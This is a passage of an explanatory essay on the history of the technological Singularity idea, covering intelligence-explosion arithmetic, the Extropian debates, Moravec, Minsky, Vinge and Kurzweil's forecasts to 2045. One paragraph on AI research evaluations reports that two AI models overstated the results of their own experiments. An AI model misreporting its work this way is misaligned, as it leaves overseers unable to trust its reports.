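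The thesis only has to hold until machines reach superintelligence. If that takes a hundred steps, returns can diminish afterwards without affecting the conclusion. The argument requires only that some ability improves itself and that other abilities improve along with it, so it doesn't depend on a single quantity called "intelligence", which many researchers doubt exists. Chalmers suggests programming as an example, since better programmers might write programs that are even better at programming. Science might then speed up too, though he thinks it less obvious that happiness or wisdom would increase.

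### How long does each doubling take?

Yudkowsky's arithmetic came from an exchange in November 1996 on the mailing list of the Extropians, a transhumanist group. Hanson had pointed out that becoming smarter might get harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each improvement. Yudkowsky (1996) answered that smartness was not even necessary, because speed alone would overcome any difficulty. He relied on the four-year series that Chalmers later quoted, in which each doubling takes two subjective years, as experienced by the computers doing the research.

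Hanson (1996) replied the next day that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had given no reason why each doubling should keep taking two subjective years. The second objection is central because Yudkowsky had assumed that every doubling is as hard as the one before, which Hanson had questioned.

A small change to the model makes the disagreement precise. Suppose that each doubling takes k times as much work as the last. After n doublings the machines run 2^n times as fast, but the next doubling takes 2 × k^n subjective years. In calendar time it therefore takes

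2 × (k/2)^n years.

If k is less than 2, the machines speed up faster than the work piles up, and the total time for infinitely many doublings is

2 + 2(k/2) + 2(k/2)² + … = 4/(2 − k) years.

With k = 1, this gives Yudkowsky's four years. With k = 2, the extra speed and difficulty cancel out, so every doubling takes two years, as it did before machines took over. With k above 2, each doubling takes longer than the last.

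| k | First three doublings (years) | Time to run 1,000 times as fast | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5 | 4 years | Infinite after 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 7.5 years | Infinite after 8 years |
| 1.9 | 2, 1.9, 1.8 | 16 years | Infinite after 40 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 20 years | Ordinary exponential growth |
| 2.5 | 2, 2.5, 3.1 | 67 years | Slower than exponential |
| 4 | 2, 4, 8 | 2,046 years | Growth in a straight line |

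So speed outruns difficulty only while k stays below 2, whereas Yudkowsky had claimed that it always does. Difficulty can still rise a good deal without preventing a runaway. If each doubling takes 50% more work than the last, the series still finishes in eight years.

In practice, k would probably change over time. It might stay near 1 until machines were thousands of times faster, then rise above 2 as they approached physical limits. Nothing would become infinite, but the burst could still change the world. Yudkowsky himself gave up the literal version in 1998, when he told the same mailing list that the series only illustrated feedback and that endless doublings at a fixed subjective pace were not plausible. He still expected explosive growth, because machines would come to think better as well as faster.

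### The 1998 debate

Hanson wanted Vinge's claims examined more carefully than the usual wide-ranging conversations allowed. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he recounts that he invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to each, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians' list for two weeks in September 1998.

Hanson found Vinge's timeline radical. He thought most thoughtful people would agree that superhuman machines might well appear if our descendants kept improving technology for a billion years, but few would agree that such machines will appear within decades and transform themselves within a few years after that.

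His own objection was that people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, so each further year of study adds less. Average scores on intelligence tests had risen for most of a century without accelerating. Computers had made chip engineers much more capable, yet Moore's law had not sped up, because the design problems had become harder at about the same rate. In the model, this would correspond to a k of about 2. Hanson added the economic argument that a machine that thinks faster makes some kinds of work cheaper, which raises output once but does not necessarily make it grow faster from then on.

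Max More, a philosopher who helped found the Extropians, doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow human-level AI and expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence and have not used it to make themselves much smarter. He also argued that fast-thinking machines would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, raise money, and work with slower people and organisations.

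In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) called More's doubt the best objection anyone had raised. He answered that a machine with every human ability would be well beyond human, because it would also have a computer's speed and precision. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue as, in effect, part of his mind, able to pause for a fraction of a second while it examined a million moves. Such a machine could also rewrite its own program, whereas people cannot rewire their brains. He expected progress to stall before the human level, while a program still could not understand its own design, and then to shoot past that level. He conceded that More could be right and that a machine might get stuck at about human ability, but thought this could last ten years at most.

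Yudkowsky's reply shows why people are a poor test of self-improvement, but it does not address the delays. Suppose that k is 1 and that every doubling also needs six months to build a factory or run experiments, however fast the designers think. The doublings then take 2.5, 1.5, 1 and 0.75 years, and so on, but never less than six months. The runaway turns into exponential growth, though the machines would still be a thousand times faster after nine years. A fixed delay of this size rules out a Singularity in the mathematical sense but not a drastic change within a decade.

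Hanson also disputed Vinge's claim that people could never understand superhuman minds. He argued that a goldfish cannot understand us because it has no abstract thought, while people can use abstract thought to reason about minds of many kinds. Vinge still leaned towards his original view, but he now found it plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman being would be no deeper than a person, though it would have extraordinarily good intuition to draw on.

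Vinge and Hanson never really engaged with each other on timing. Vinge reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence looked plausible if progress continued for some more years, and progress after that would be harder to understand than past progress. Neither point implies a sudden change, but Vinge still thought a very sudden one was the most likely outcome. He thought the second most likely was no Singularity at all, because people might fail to manage complex software. Hanson gave up trying to get a more precise claim from him and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge meant little more than big changes after superhuman minds arrive.

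### Limits and diminishing returns

Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot handheld computer, objected in IEEE Spectrum's *Tech Luminaries Address Singularity* (2008) that there are limits to how large and fast computers can be. He argued that a computer that designed faster computers would speed up progress for a while, but we would only reach the same limits a little sooner, with no runaway growth. This is a sound objection to infinite growth. Chalmers accepts that physics sets limits but replies that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near them. If he is right, machines could far surpass human intelligence before reaching those limits.

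In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly that defenders of the hypothesis make very strong assumptions about growth and offer too little evidence for them. He points out that good ideas tend to get harder to find, that a single slow stage can hold up a whole process, and that computing needs energy and materials. He cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as much research effort in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

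That figure gives a rough estimate of k. Chips went through about 21 doublings in the period, so the effort behind each doubling rose by about 15%. If people did all the work, k was about 1.15, and machines that took over the research would finish the series in less than five years. But the researchers also had better and better computers. If each researcher's output had doubled every time chips did, the real work per doubling would have grown 2.3 times, and there would be no runaway. The true value of k is presumably between 1.15 and 2.3, since computers did some of the work and people did the rest. So the rising effort needed for chip research, often cited as evidence against an explosion, is compatible with one if computers were doing a small enough share of the work.

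### Machines that do AI research

Katja Grace and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. One question described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. Of those who answered, 29% thought it likely or quite likely that this argument was broadly correct, 21% gave it about even chances, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. Machines did almost no AI research at the time, so the respondents had little to observe when they made these judgments.

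*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent ran them. It needed less than half as much computing for its experiments as the best of 24 human experts on each task, and this efficiency had been doubling about every three months since December 2025. Fast thinkers must still wait for experiments, as More argued, but a machine that chooses its experiments well needs fewer of them.

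The evidence is less favourable to the argument when machines must come up with new ideas rather than choose good experiments. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already had information about the method, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent. If machines can only refine people's ideas, the self-improvement loop can run no faster than people supply new ones.

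In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), the evaluation group METR examined figures that OpenAI had published about its own models. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. METR calculated that it had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although the usual trends would have suggested a slowdown. The argument predicts faster progress once machines do much of the research, but these figures do not show how much of the speed-up came from machines and how much from human ideas or larger computers. A single jump to a faster pace would also fit Hanson's view that better tools bring one-time gains. In a runaway, the pace would keep rising, and less than a year of data is too little to distinguish the two.

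## How did the idea spread in the 1990s?

In the mid-1990s the group most devoted to the Singularity had fewer than a thousand members and mailing-list readers. The idea spread beyond this group because well-known scientists were describing something similar in popular magazines, Vinge let anyone copy his essay, and science fiction writers put the Singularity into their stories. By 2000 some followers wanted to bring about the Singularity as well as predict it.

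### Roboticists write for the public

Moravec was working on robot vision at Stanford University when *Analog* published his article *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978). Programs could do algebra and play decent chess, but they were very poor at seeing, hearing and common sense. Moravec blamed the hardware and used two methods to estimate that it was up to a million times too slow.

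Moravec first estimated how much work human vision does. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated each view as a picture of a million dots, and the eye handles about ten pictures a second. He took the visual part of the brain to be a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons needed for one simple operation on a picture. That gives a thousand operations on each picture, or 10,000 a second. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI research, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He cut this figure to 100,000 because a computer could skip some of the work.

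For his other estimate, which covered the whole brain, he assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off a thousand times a second. That gives 40 trillion bits a second, while the PDP-10 processed about 8.5 million. Moravec called the ratio "about a million", though it is nearer five million. The error hardly affects his forecast, because the price of computing was falling tenfold every five years, and at that rate a factor of five takes less than four years.

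In 1978 a machine almost as powerful as the PDP-10 cost about $1,000, so a million of them would have cost $1 billion. Moravec expected prices to fall a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that, which would bring the cost of human-level computing power down to $1 million by about 1988. At the usual rate, the same fall would have taken 15 years. He also supposed that software would keep pace, mainly because big computers help people write programs. Vinge's 1993 forecast relied on the same basic method.

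Like Good, Moravec expected intelligent machines to design better ones. Machines would also be far cheaper to keep in space than people. Communities with more machines would grow faster, until humans were a "parasitic drag" and their share of the population fell towards zero. He thought this might not be so bad, because human culture would survive in the machines and be better able to cope with asteroids and plagues.

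He described a way for "the egomaniacs among us" to keep up, in an early and detailed account of mind uploading. A surgeon, probably a robot, opens the skull of a conscious patient and studies a clump of about 100 neurons. It writes a program that imitates the clump and connects the program to the surrounding brain. The patient presses a button to switch between the neurons and the program. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the neurons and starts on the next clump. Eventually the whole mind runs on a computer, and the patient has never lost consciousness. The mind can then think a thousand times faster, keep backup copies, travel to the moon by radio and merge its memories with those of other people.

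The button can't prove that nothing has changed, because the patient will report no change either way if the program sends the right signals to the rest of the brain. Moravec replied that no better test exists. *Superhumanism*, Platt's magazine profile from the 1990s, says Moravec had argued in high school that if someone's neurons were replaced one by one and the result still acted human in every way, nobody could prove that it wasn't human.

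Moravec developed these ideas in two books, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, credit him with setting the main direction for later popular writing about transcendent machines, which Kurzweil then brought to a wider public. *Robot* describes a "Mind Fire" of machine intelligence sweeping across the universe. The 1978 article had ended with a similar idea, that the whole universe might turn into one thinking entity.

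Moravec changed his predicted dates much more than his vision of the future. He told Platt that in the 1970s he had hoped for human-level machines by the mid-1980s. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he expected cheap machines to have the necessary power in the 2020s. He told Platt that by about 2040 robots would do every job better than people, who would live on a tax paid by robot-run companies. Platt objected that such companies might cheat, and that rules against cheating would be open to cheating too. Moravec agreed that the system was unstable. He said that designing the machines and the laws to control them would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

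*Mind Children* drew strong criticism as well as praise. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), complained that the book was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. The mathematician Roger Penrose, as Platt notes, twice used the word "horrific" in *Matter Over Mind* (1990), his review for The New York Review of Books. Vinge said that Moravec "puts the rest of the technological optimists to shame", and added that he meant this as praise.

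Minsky described a similar future in *Scientific American* in 1994. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, he argued that medicine could not lengthen life indefinitely, so people would eventually replace every part of the body and brain and become machines. He answered the title's question "Yes, but they will be our children," and borrowed Moravec's phrase "mind-children" for the minds that would follow. They might think a million times faster than people, so that half a minute would seem as long as a year.

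He supported this with a small estimate of human memory. In experiments that the psychologist Thomas Landauer had reviewed, nobody learned and remembered more than about two bits of information a second for any long period. At that rate, someone who studied for 12 hours a day for 100 years would learn about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. But the estimate only covers what people can later recall or recognise in a test. Minsky admitted that nobody had a good estimate for skills such as painting or skiing, and the figure is a poor guide to how much of the brain one would have to copy.

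He also tried his ideas on several audiences, and at least three quarters of the listeners thought human lives were already too long. His scientist friends mostly disagreed and said they could use many centuries. These polls were informal, but they suggest that the idea still had little support outside technical circles.

Moravec's 1978 article and Minsky's made thinking machines and uploaded minds familiar, and gave these ideas the authority of two leading laboratories. Neither article uses the word "Singularity". Other people connected the ideas with Vinge's term.

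### The Extropians

The Extropians made many of these connections. They took their name from "extropy", a word they coined for the opposite of entropy, which is the measure of disorder in physics. Max More and his friend Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. *The Extropian Creed*, a later account of the movement, puts the first print run at 50 copies. A mailing list followed in 1991 and a conference in 1994.

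More reviewed *Mind Children* in the magazine's second issue under his original name, Max O'Connor, according to Reboil's online index, *Extropy*. The group's FAQ lists the book among ten basic works. Moravec later wrote for the magazine, and Minsky gave the main speech at the 1995 conference.

Besides the Singularity, Extropians discussed longer lives, electronic money, drugs to improve the mind, space colonies and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. Most were libertarians, and More suggested that private ownership of the oceans and the air would reduce pollution. The British journalist Jim McClellan visited them in Los Angeles for *The Tomorrow People* (1995), an *Observer* cover story, and found people with new names, a special handshake and a greeting, "Upward and Outward!" The *Observer* introduced them as a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult",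 though McClellan noted that scientists in respectable laboratories were discussing the same ideas.

McClellan counted about 360 paid-up members of the Extropy Institute and another 500 people following the mailing list. More told him that the Institute was only just getting by. In *Extropy Institute information* (1997), More listed the basic American membership fee as $30 a year, so 360 members would have brought in roughly $11,000. The Institute counted 165 people at its third conference, in August 1997.

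By then *Extropy* had become a glossy magazine, which major bookstores sold until late 1996, according to the Extropy Institute. It ran to 17 printed issues before moving to the web. The Institute's descriptions include no circulation figure for these later years.

The list's early years are also hard to reconstruct. In August 1996 More told a subscriber that there was no archive of the first five years and that the current one was only a couple of weeks old. Some figures survive in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23* (1994), which a reader named Wilson forwarded to another list. It shows 24 messages from 21 people between 23 May and 3 June 1994, but Wilson said the list had gone quiet, so this was not a typical period.

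The group also kept a glossary, and More posted an updated version in December 2001. It defines the Singularity as a time when evolution under our own guidance speeds up so much that "nothing beyond that time can reliably be conceived". This definition combines the accelerating change and event horizon senses of the term. The entry credits "Vernor Vinge, 1986", the year of *Marooned in Realtime*, which suggests that the Extropians knew the idea from his novel rather than his 1983 column.

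In the surviving posts, members test the idea as well as celebrate it. In 1998 Hal Finney, a programmer, questioned the popular comparison between a human facing a superhuman mind and an insect facing a human. A butterfly has a crude model of the world in which large animals are possible threats, and this is enough for it to avoid people. He suggested that humans might likewise predict some simple things about minds they could never understand. This is a fair point, but such predictions may not protect humans, just as avoiding people does not help a butterfly when a farmer ploughs up its meadow.

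Damien Sullivan argued that the Singularity may already have happened. No single person fully understands a Boeing 747, he wrote, yet markets and companies can bring together enough people to build one. Companies exceed any individual's understanding, but they still depend on human minds working at human speed. Sullivan's example therefore fits the event horizon sense of the Singularity better than the intelligence explosion sense.

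Another member, Mike Lorrey, made a point similar to Moravec's, that the Singularity would recede like a horizon as people grew smarter. Vinge agreed but doubted whether someone who became greater than human would still be the same person. He wrote that one could call a child an enhanced embryo, but the change is so great that "horizon" seems the wrong word for it.

Yudkowsky summed up the debate in a parody of the King James Bible, in which the Singularity appears to each expert in the terms of his own profession. Vinge the mathematician sees models breaking down, Hanson the economist sees rapid but predictable growth, and Yudkowsky sees intelligence tearing up the foundations of the world. The parody describes the list well, because its members agreed on the word more than on a theory. This helped the idea spread but also made it hard to define.

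### An essay anyone could copy

Vinge presented "The Coming Technological Singularity" at a symposium held in Ohio on 30 and 31 March 1993 and sponsored by the Ohio Aerospace Institute and NASA's Lewis Research Center. The paper first appeared in the conference proceedings, which few people outside the field would have seen. A slightly changed version came out that winter in *Whole Earth Review*, a Californian magazine about tools, ecology and new ideas.

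The essay spread furthest on the early web. Vinge added a notice allowing anyone to copy it for noncommercial purposes if they copied all of it, including the notice. Moravec put a copy on his website at Carnegie Mellon University, and Geraci and Robinson still cited that copy more than 25 years after the symposium. Nobody had to report copies, so there is no reliable count of readers.

The notice also helped keep the argument intact. A complete copy included Vinge's forecast, his doubts about it and the signs that would suggest it was wrong. People who came across the word in a story or a newspaper usually got much less of the argument.

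### Stories and a first book

Marc Stiegler's "The Gentle Seduction", which *Analog* published in April 1989, follows a woman who dislikes technology but accepts one small improvement after another until she has become far more than human. She changes without any sudden break, so the story fits Moravec's view of the change better than Vinge's. It is also more inviting than the empty Earth of *Marooned in Realtime*.

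By the mid-1990s writers were using the Singularity to argue about politics. In *The Stone Canal* (1996), by the Scottish writer Ken MacLeod, a speaker wants humanity to control the Singularity as people once learned to control fire. In MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* (1998), the source of the phrase "the Rapture for nerds", a socialist Earth confronts uploaded minds living on Jupiter. The founders of the Jupiter group had seized resources, killed many of their companions and copied others to use as slaves.

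Some Extropians recognised themselves in MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division*. In a message to the list titled *MacLeod's Cassini Division*, Hanson (2000) wrote, "People like us are clearly the bad guys in the book." He noticed that MacLeod accepted most of their technical ideas, including uploading, and objected only to their selfishness. Hanson admitted that list members often struck outsiders as selfish and unsophisticated, but he did not think this would matter. He argued that large social forces bring about most change, and that a few technical people in an obscure laboratory were never going to take over the world.

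SF Encyclopedia lists other 1990s novels that deal with the Singularity, including Masaki Yamada's *Ada* (1994), which features a far-future version of the 19th-century mathematician Ada Lovelace. Some authors ended their stories just before the event, so they didn't have to describe what came after.

In spring 1994 an anonymous writer in the magazine *Science Fiction Eye*, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, mocked enthusiasm for the Singularity as an illness. Sufferers talked excitedly about it and thought it pointless to work in "doomed" industries such as microelectronics (boring) and genetic engineering (obsolete). The writer assumed that readers had "all seen the effects", so believers must already have been a familiar type in science fiction circles, only a year after Vinge's symposium paper. The joke also contained a serious criticism, which the Extropians were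 soon making themselves, that people who expect superhuman minds to solve everything soon have no reason to work now.

Damien Broderick wrote the first popular book about the Singularity, *The Spike*, which Reed published as a paperback in Australia in 1997. The title refers to the shape of the curve, and he expected the upheaval around 2050, "or maybe even 2030". Broderick was active on the Extropians' list, so his book brought the group's discussions to readers outside it. But the book had no American edition until 2001, when Tor published a revised version. Kurzweil had published a bestseller on a similar theme in the meantime.

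### From believing to campaigning

In 1991 an Extropian who called himself Mark Plus coined the word "Singularitarian" for someone who believes in the concept of a Singularity. His definition did not require the person to do anything about it.

That worried Anders Sandberg, then an active member of the list. In December 1996, in a discussion titled "Singularity-worship", he warned that the concept had "all the earmarks of an idea that can lead to cultishness, and passivity". Yudkowsky could not see why it would. He thought the Singularity made present work more valuable, because people could stop worrying about the far future and concentrate on the next steps. Then he heard from a professor who had liked his 1996 essay on the subject and said he might retire. Yudkowsky reported this to the list in a message titled *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0* (1997).

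By September 1998 he was describing the Singularity as a project. "Why do I believe the Singularity will happen?" he wrote to the list. "Because I, personally, think I can do it." He thought he could build a mind with superhuman scientific ability within five years, given a computer as powerful as the brain and a research effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. He added that other people might do it too, but offered little evidence beyond his confidence in his own field. Two years later, Hanson dismissed this kind of plan as a science fiction fantasy.

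Yudkowsky then took over the word "Singularitarian" from Mark Plus. In a quotation on the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky says Plus "didn't do much with it", so he asked for ownership of the term when he decided to build a movement, and Plus agreed. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), Yudkowsky defined a Singularitarian as a "friend of the Singularity", someone who supports it and helps to bring it about. He co-founded the Singularity Institute the same year to help bring about the Singularity.

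Under the new definition, Singularitarians had to act, but their beliefs and motives could vary. A person or even an AI could qualify while wanting only one kind of Singularity, treating it as a means to something else, or helping out of curiosity. "Singularity" could mean either greater-than-human intelligence or just very fast technological change.

This answered Sandberg's complaint about passivity, since someone who just waited no longer counted as a Singularitarian. It did less to address cultishness, because a movement with principles and a name for its members looks more like a sect than a scattered group of people with the same expectation does. It also gave critics something to argue about besides whether the prediction was right, because people who try to make a prediction come true may do harm even if they fail.

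The activist meaning never fully replaced the older one. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil used "singularitarian" for anyone who understands the Singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life, so his readers could call themselves singularitarians without joining anything.

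## How does Kurzweil get from computing trends to 2045?

Kurzweil extrapolates the falling price of computing to calculate when machines will match one human brain and when they will far exceed all human brains combined. He expects brain research to supply the software in time. He concludes that AI will reach the human level by 2029 and that the Singularity will come in 2045. He set out the argument in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), expanded it in his 2001 essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns", and gave the fullest version in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

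### Five kinds of hardware

Moore's law covers only chips, which date from about 1958. Kurzweil wanted a longer record, so he measured how many calculations a second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. In the essay, he plotted this figure for 49 calculators and computers from across the 20th century. The machines used five technologies in turn: electromechanical devices (as in the machines that tabulated the 1890 US census), relays (switches that an electric current opens and closes), vacuum tubes, separate transistors and chips.

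He drew the graph on a scale where each step up means ten times as much, so that steady exponential growth would make a straight line. The machines made a line that curved upwards. Doubling had taken three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and only about one year by 2001. He fitted the points with the formula

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11),

where S is the number of calculations a second for $1,000 and y is the year. For 1900 it gives about one calculation every 28 hours, and for 2000 about 2.5 billion a second. The doubling time shrinks from about four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2000 and eight months in 2045. So Kurzweil's forecast needs more than a continuation of past growth, because the growth must also keep speeding up.

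He made the same assumption in the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009). As a student at MIT, he had shared an IBM computer that filled half a building. A mobile phone in 2009 was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful, so computing per dollar had increased a billionfold in roughly 40 years. He expected another billionfold increase in the next 25 years. A billion is about 30 doublings, so the average doubling time would have to fall from 16 months to ten.

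Kurzweil explains the acceleration with a simple model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power:

V = a × W and dW/dt = b × V.

Together these make knowledge grow at a rate proportional to how much there already is, which is ordinary exponential growth. He then adds that spending on computing also grows exponentially, since better computers attract more money, and this produces the double exponential. The essay gives the wrong solution to this second version, with an exponent that grows only as the square of time, but an appendix to the 2005 book corrects the error.

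The model depends heavily on the second assumption. If each discovery took more computing than the last, so that knowledge grew only with the square root of computing power, and spending stayed level, V would grow as the square of time rather than exponentially. Kurzweil also considers hyperbolic growth but rejects it because matter and energy seem finite and a double exponential fits his data.

### Why the curve should not level off

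Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows a logistic curve, but he argues that when one levels off a new one takes over, so growth across the series stays exponential. Engineers in the 1950s kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further. By then transistors were already being sold in portable radios, and computer makers switched to them. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow, perhaps ones made of carbon nanotubes, which are cylinders about ten atoms across.

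The evidence for this link is that computing had already changed technology four times without slowing down. Kurzweil also argues that when engineers can see a limit coming, companies invest in finding a replacement. That investment makes a successor more likely but does not guarantee that one exists. Kurzweil grants that transport has reached a plateau, and explains that cheap communication now meets many of the needs that travel used to serve. He may be right, but this still means that a technology can reach the top of its curve and stay there.

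Kurzweil's more general reason for confidence is what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, Kurzweil (2004) stated it as a law of evolution in which each stage produces more capable methods that the next stage uses, so progress speeds up. On this view, technology continues biological evolution. Rabbits that reach a new continent multiply until they run out of food, but he thinks an evolutionary process doesn't run out of resources in this way, because it draws mainly on its own earlier products and a varied environment.

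The 2005 book divides the history of the universe into six epochs on this principle.

| Epoch | What carries the information |
|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atoms and molecules |
| 2. Biology | DNA |
| 3. Brains | Patterns of nerve cells |
| 4. Technology | Designs for hardware and software |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Minds that are partly biological and partly machine |
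| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy throughout the universe |

The Singularity begins with the fifth epoch. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganises matter to compute as efficiently as physics allows. The first four epochs cover the past and the last two are forecasts, but Kurzweil presents all six as one series.

To show that the series speeds up, Kurzweil plotted major events by how long ago each happened and how long it took until the next one. His chart, in the chapter on The Kurzweil Library's website, runs from the origin of life, two billion years before the next milestone, to the personal computer, 14 years before the World Wide Web. Both scales are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line. He expected the objection that he had chosen events to fit the trend, so he combined 15 lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*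 and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The physicist Theodore Modis had grouped events from 13 lists into 28 milestones, which showed the same trend. Critics still dispute what such charts can prove.

Kurzweil calculates the 2045 date using only figures for computing and the brain, not these milestones. The chart matters because it makes the growth of computing look like the latest part of a process billions of years old, and therefore unlikely to stop within a few decades.

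### Twenty thousand years in a century

Kurzweil compares people who expect steady change to a man who watches lily pads double every few days on his lake. The pads cover less than 1% of the lake, so he goes on holiday, and seven doublings later they have covered all of it and killed his fish. When a Nobel laureate on a panel said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil agreed that they needed a hundred years of progress at the current rate, but he thought the world would make that much progress in 25 years.

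He assumes that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. On that basis, he calculates, the 21st century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. The figure comes out if one counts each decade at the rate it reaches by its end. The first decade then counts as 20 years, the second as 40, and so on up to 10,240 for the last:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

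This overstates the total, since the rate reaches its final value only at the end of each decade. Adding up the progress continuously gives

(10/ln 2) × (1,024 − 1) ≈ 14,800 years.

The "century of progress" in 25 years has the same flaw. Kurzweil gets 100 years of progress by adding 20 + 40 + 40, which applies the rate at the end of each period to the whole period. Adding continuously gives only 67, and reaching 100 would take about 30 years. The flaw does not affect his claim that the 21st century will bring about a thousand times as much progress as the 20th, because ten doublings multiply the total by 1,024 as long as one uses the same method for both centuries.

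The assumed doubling time matters much more than the method of counting. Kurzweil estimated it from how long new communications technologies took to reach a quarter of Americans. The telephone took 35 years, radio 31 and the Web seven. Between the mobile phone and the Web, the adoption time fell by 7.4% a year, which would halve it in nine years. But between the personal computer and the mobile phone it fell by only 2.6% a year, and the average from radio to the Web was 1.6%. At that average rate, the 21st century would bring about 250 years of progress, not 14,800. The famous figure therefore rests largely on the drop in adoption time between the mobile phone and the Web, and on the assumption that quick adoption means quick progress.

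### Matching the brain

Kurzweil's dates for machine intelligence depend on how much computing a brain does. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. In 2005 he relied instead on three attempts to copy what particular parts of the nervous system do:

- Moravec estimated that the image-processing part of the retina does the work of a billion computer instructions a second. The brain is 75,000 times heavier, which suggests about 10^14 for the whole.
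- The engineer Lloyd Watts estimated that locating sounds as well as people do takes 10^11 calculations a second. The regions responsible contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, which again suggests about 10^14.
- A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, needed 10^8 calculations a second. The same amount of computing per neuron would come to 10^15 for the whole brain.

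He adopted 10^16 to be safe. For copying a particular person's mind, which might require a model of every neuron, he allowed up to 10^19. All three estimates start from brain regions that engineers understand fairly well, and they depend on the rest of the brain needing about as much computing for its size. Nobody knew whether this was true for reasoning or language.

But an error in Kurzweil's estimate would make little difference to the date if computing keeps improving as he expects. He calculated that if the estimate were a thousand times too low, the Singularity would come only about eight years later, and if it were a billion times too low, about 21 years later. His formula gives 10^16 calculations a second for $1,000 around 2023. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he brought this forward to 2020, partly because special-purpose chips and idle computers on the internet could provide extra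 power.

Powerful hardware still needs software, and Kurzweil proposed to get it from the brain. In 2005 researchers had models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and the resolution of brain scanners was doubling about every year. He expected working models of every region by the mid-2020s. Later, robots the size of blood cells ("nanobots") would travel through the brain's capillaries and record its connections from close by. In his 2001 essay he expected nanobots only around 2030, so the models would have to come mainly from coarser scans.

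He also argued that the brain's design is simpler than the brain looks. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes of information, but much of it is repetitive, and he thought it could be compressed to between 30 and 100 million bytes, about the size of a word processor at the time. The genome must therefore build a hundred trillion connections from fairly compact rules, with the environment adding detail as a person learns. This is a reasonable argument that the starting design is manageable in size, but it does little to show that researchers will find the rules soon, since short instructions can be very hard to work out from their results.

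Kurzweil argues that scans, data and models of the brain are all improving exponentially, but he does not convert that growth into a number of years until the software is ready. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of his argument, identifies this as a gap. Even if data grows exponentially, understanding of the brain could still lag decades behind the hardware. Kurzweil acknowledged in Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity* that the hardware would come first and that researchers would still be working out the brain's methods in 2020.

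The date of 2029 allows a few years after the mid-2020s to combine the two. Kurzweil predicted, and made a bet, that by then a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges question a hidden correspondent and try to tell whether it is a person or a machine. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes a broader version of the prediction, that by 2029 an AI will do "everything that any human being can do".

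### Why 2045?

Human-level AI would immediately have some advantages over people. Kurzweil had spent years training a computer to recognise speech, but anyone could then copy the result in seconds, whereas nobody can copy another person's knowledge of French. Machines would also be able to read and rewrite their own programs. Even so, he puts the Singularity 16 years after human-level AI. He gets there by comparing the computing power that the world makes each year with that of all human brains:

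1. Ten billion brains at 10^16 calculations a second each make 10^26.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations a second.
3. The world will then spend about $1 trillion a year on computing, so each year's new machines will add 10^26, as much as all human brains.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26. Each year's new machines will then be a billion times as powerful as all human brains.

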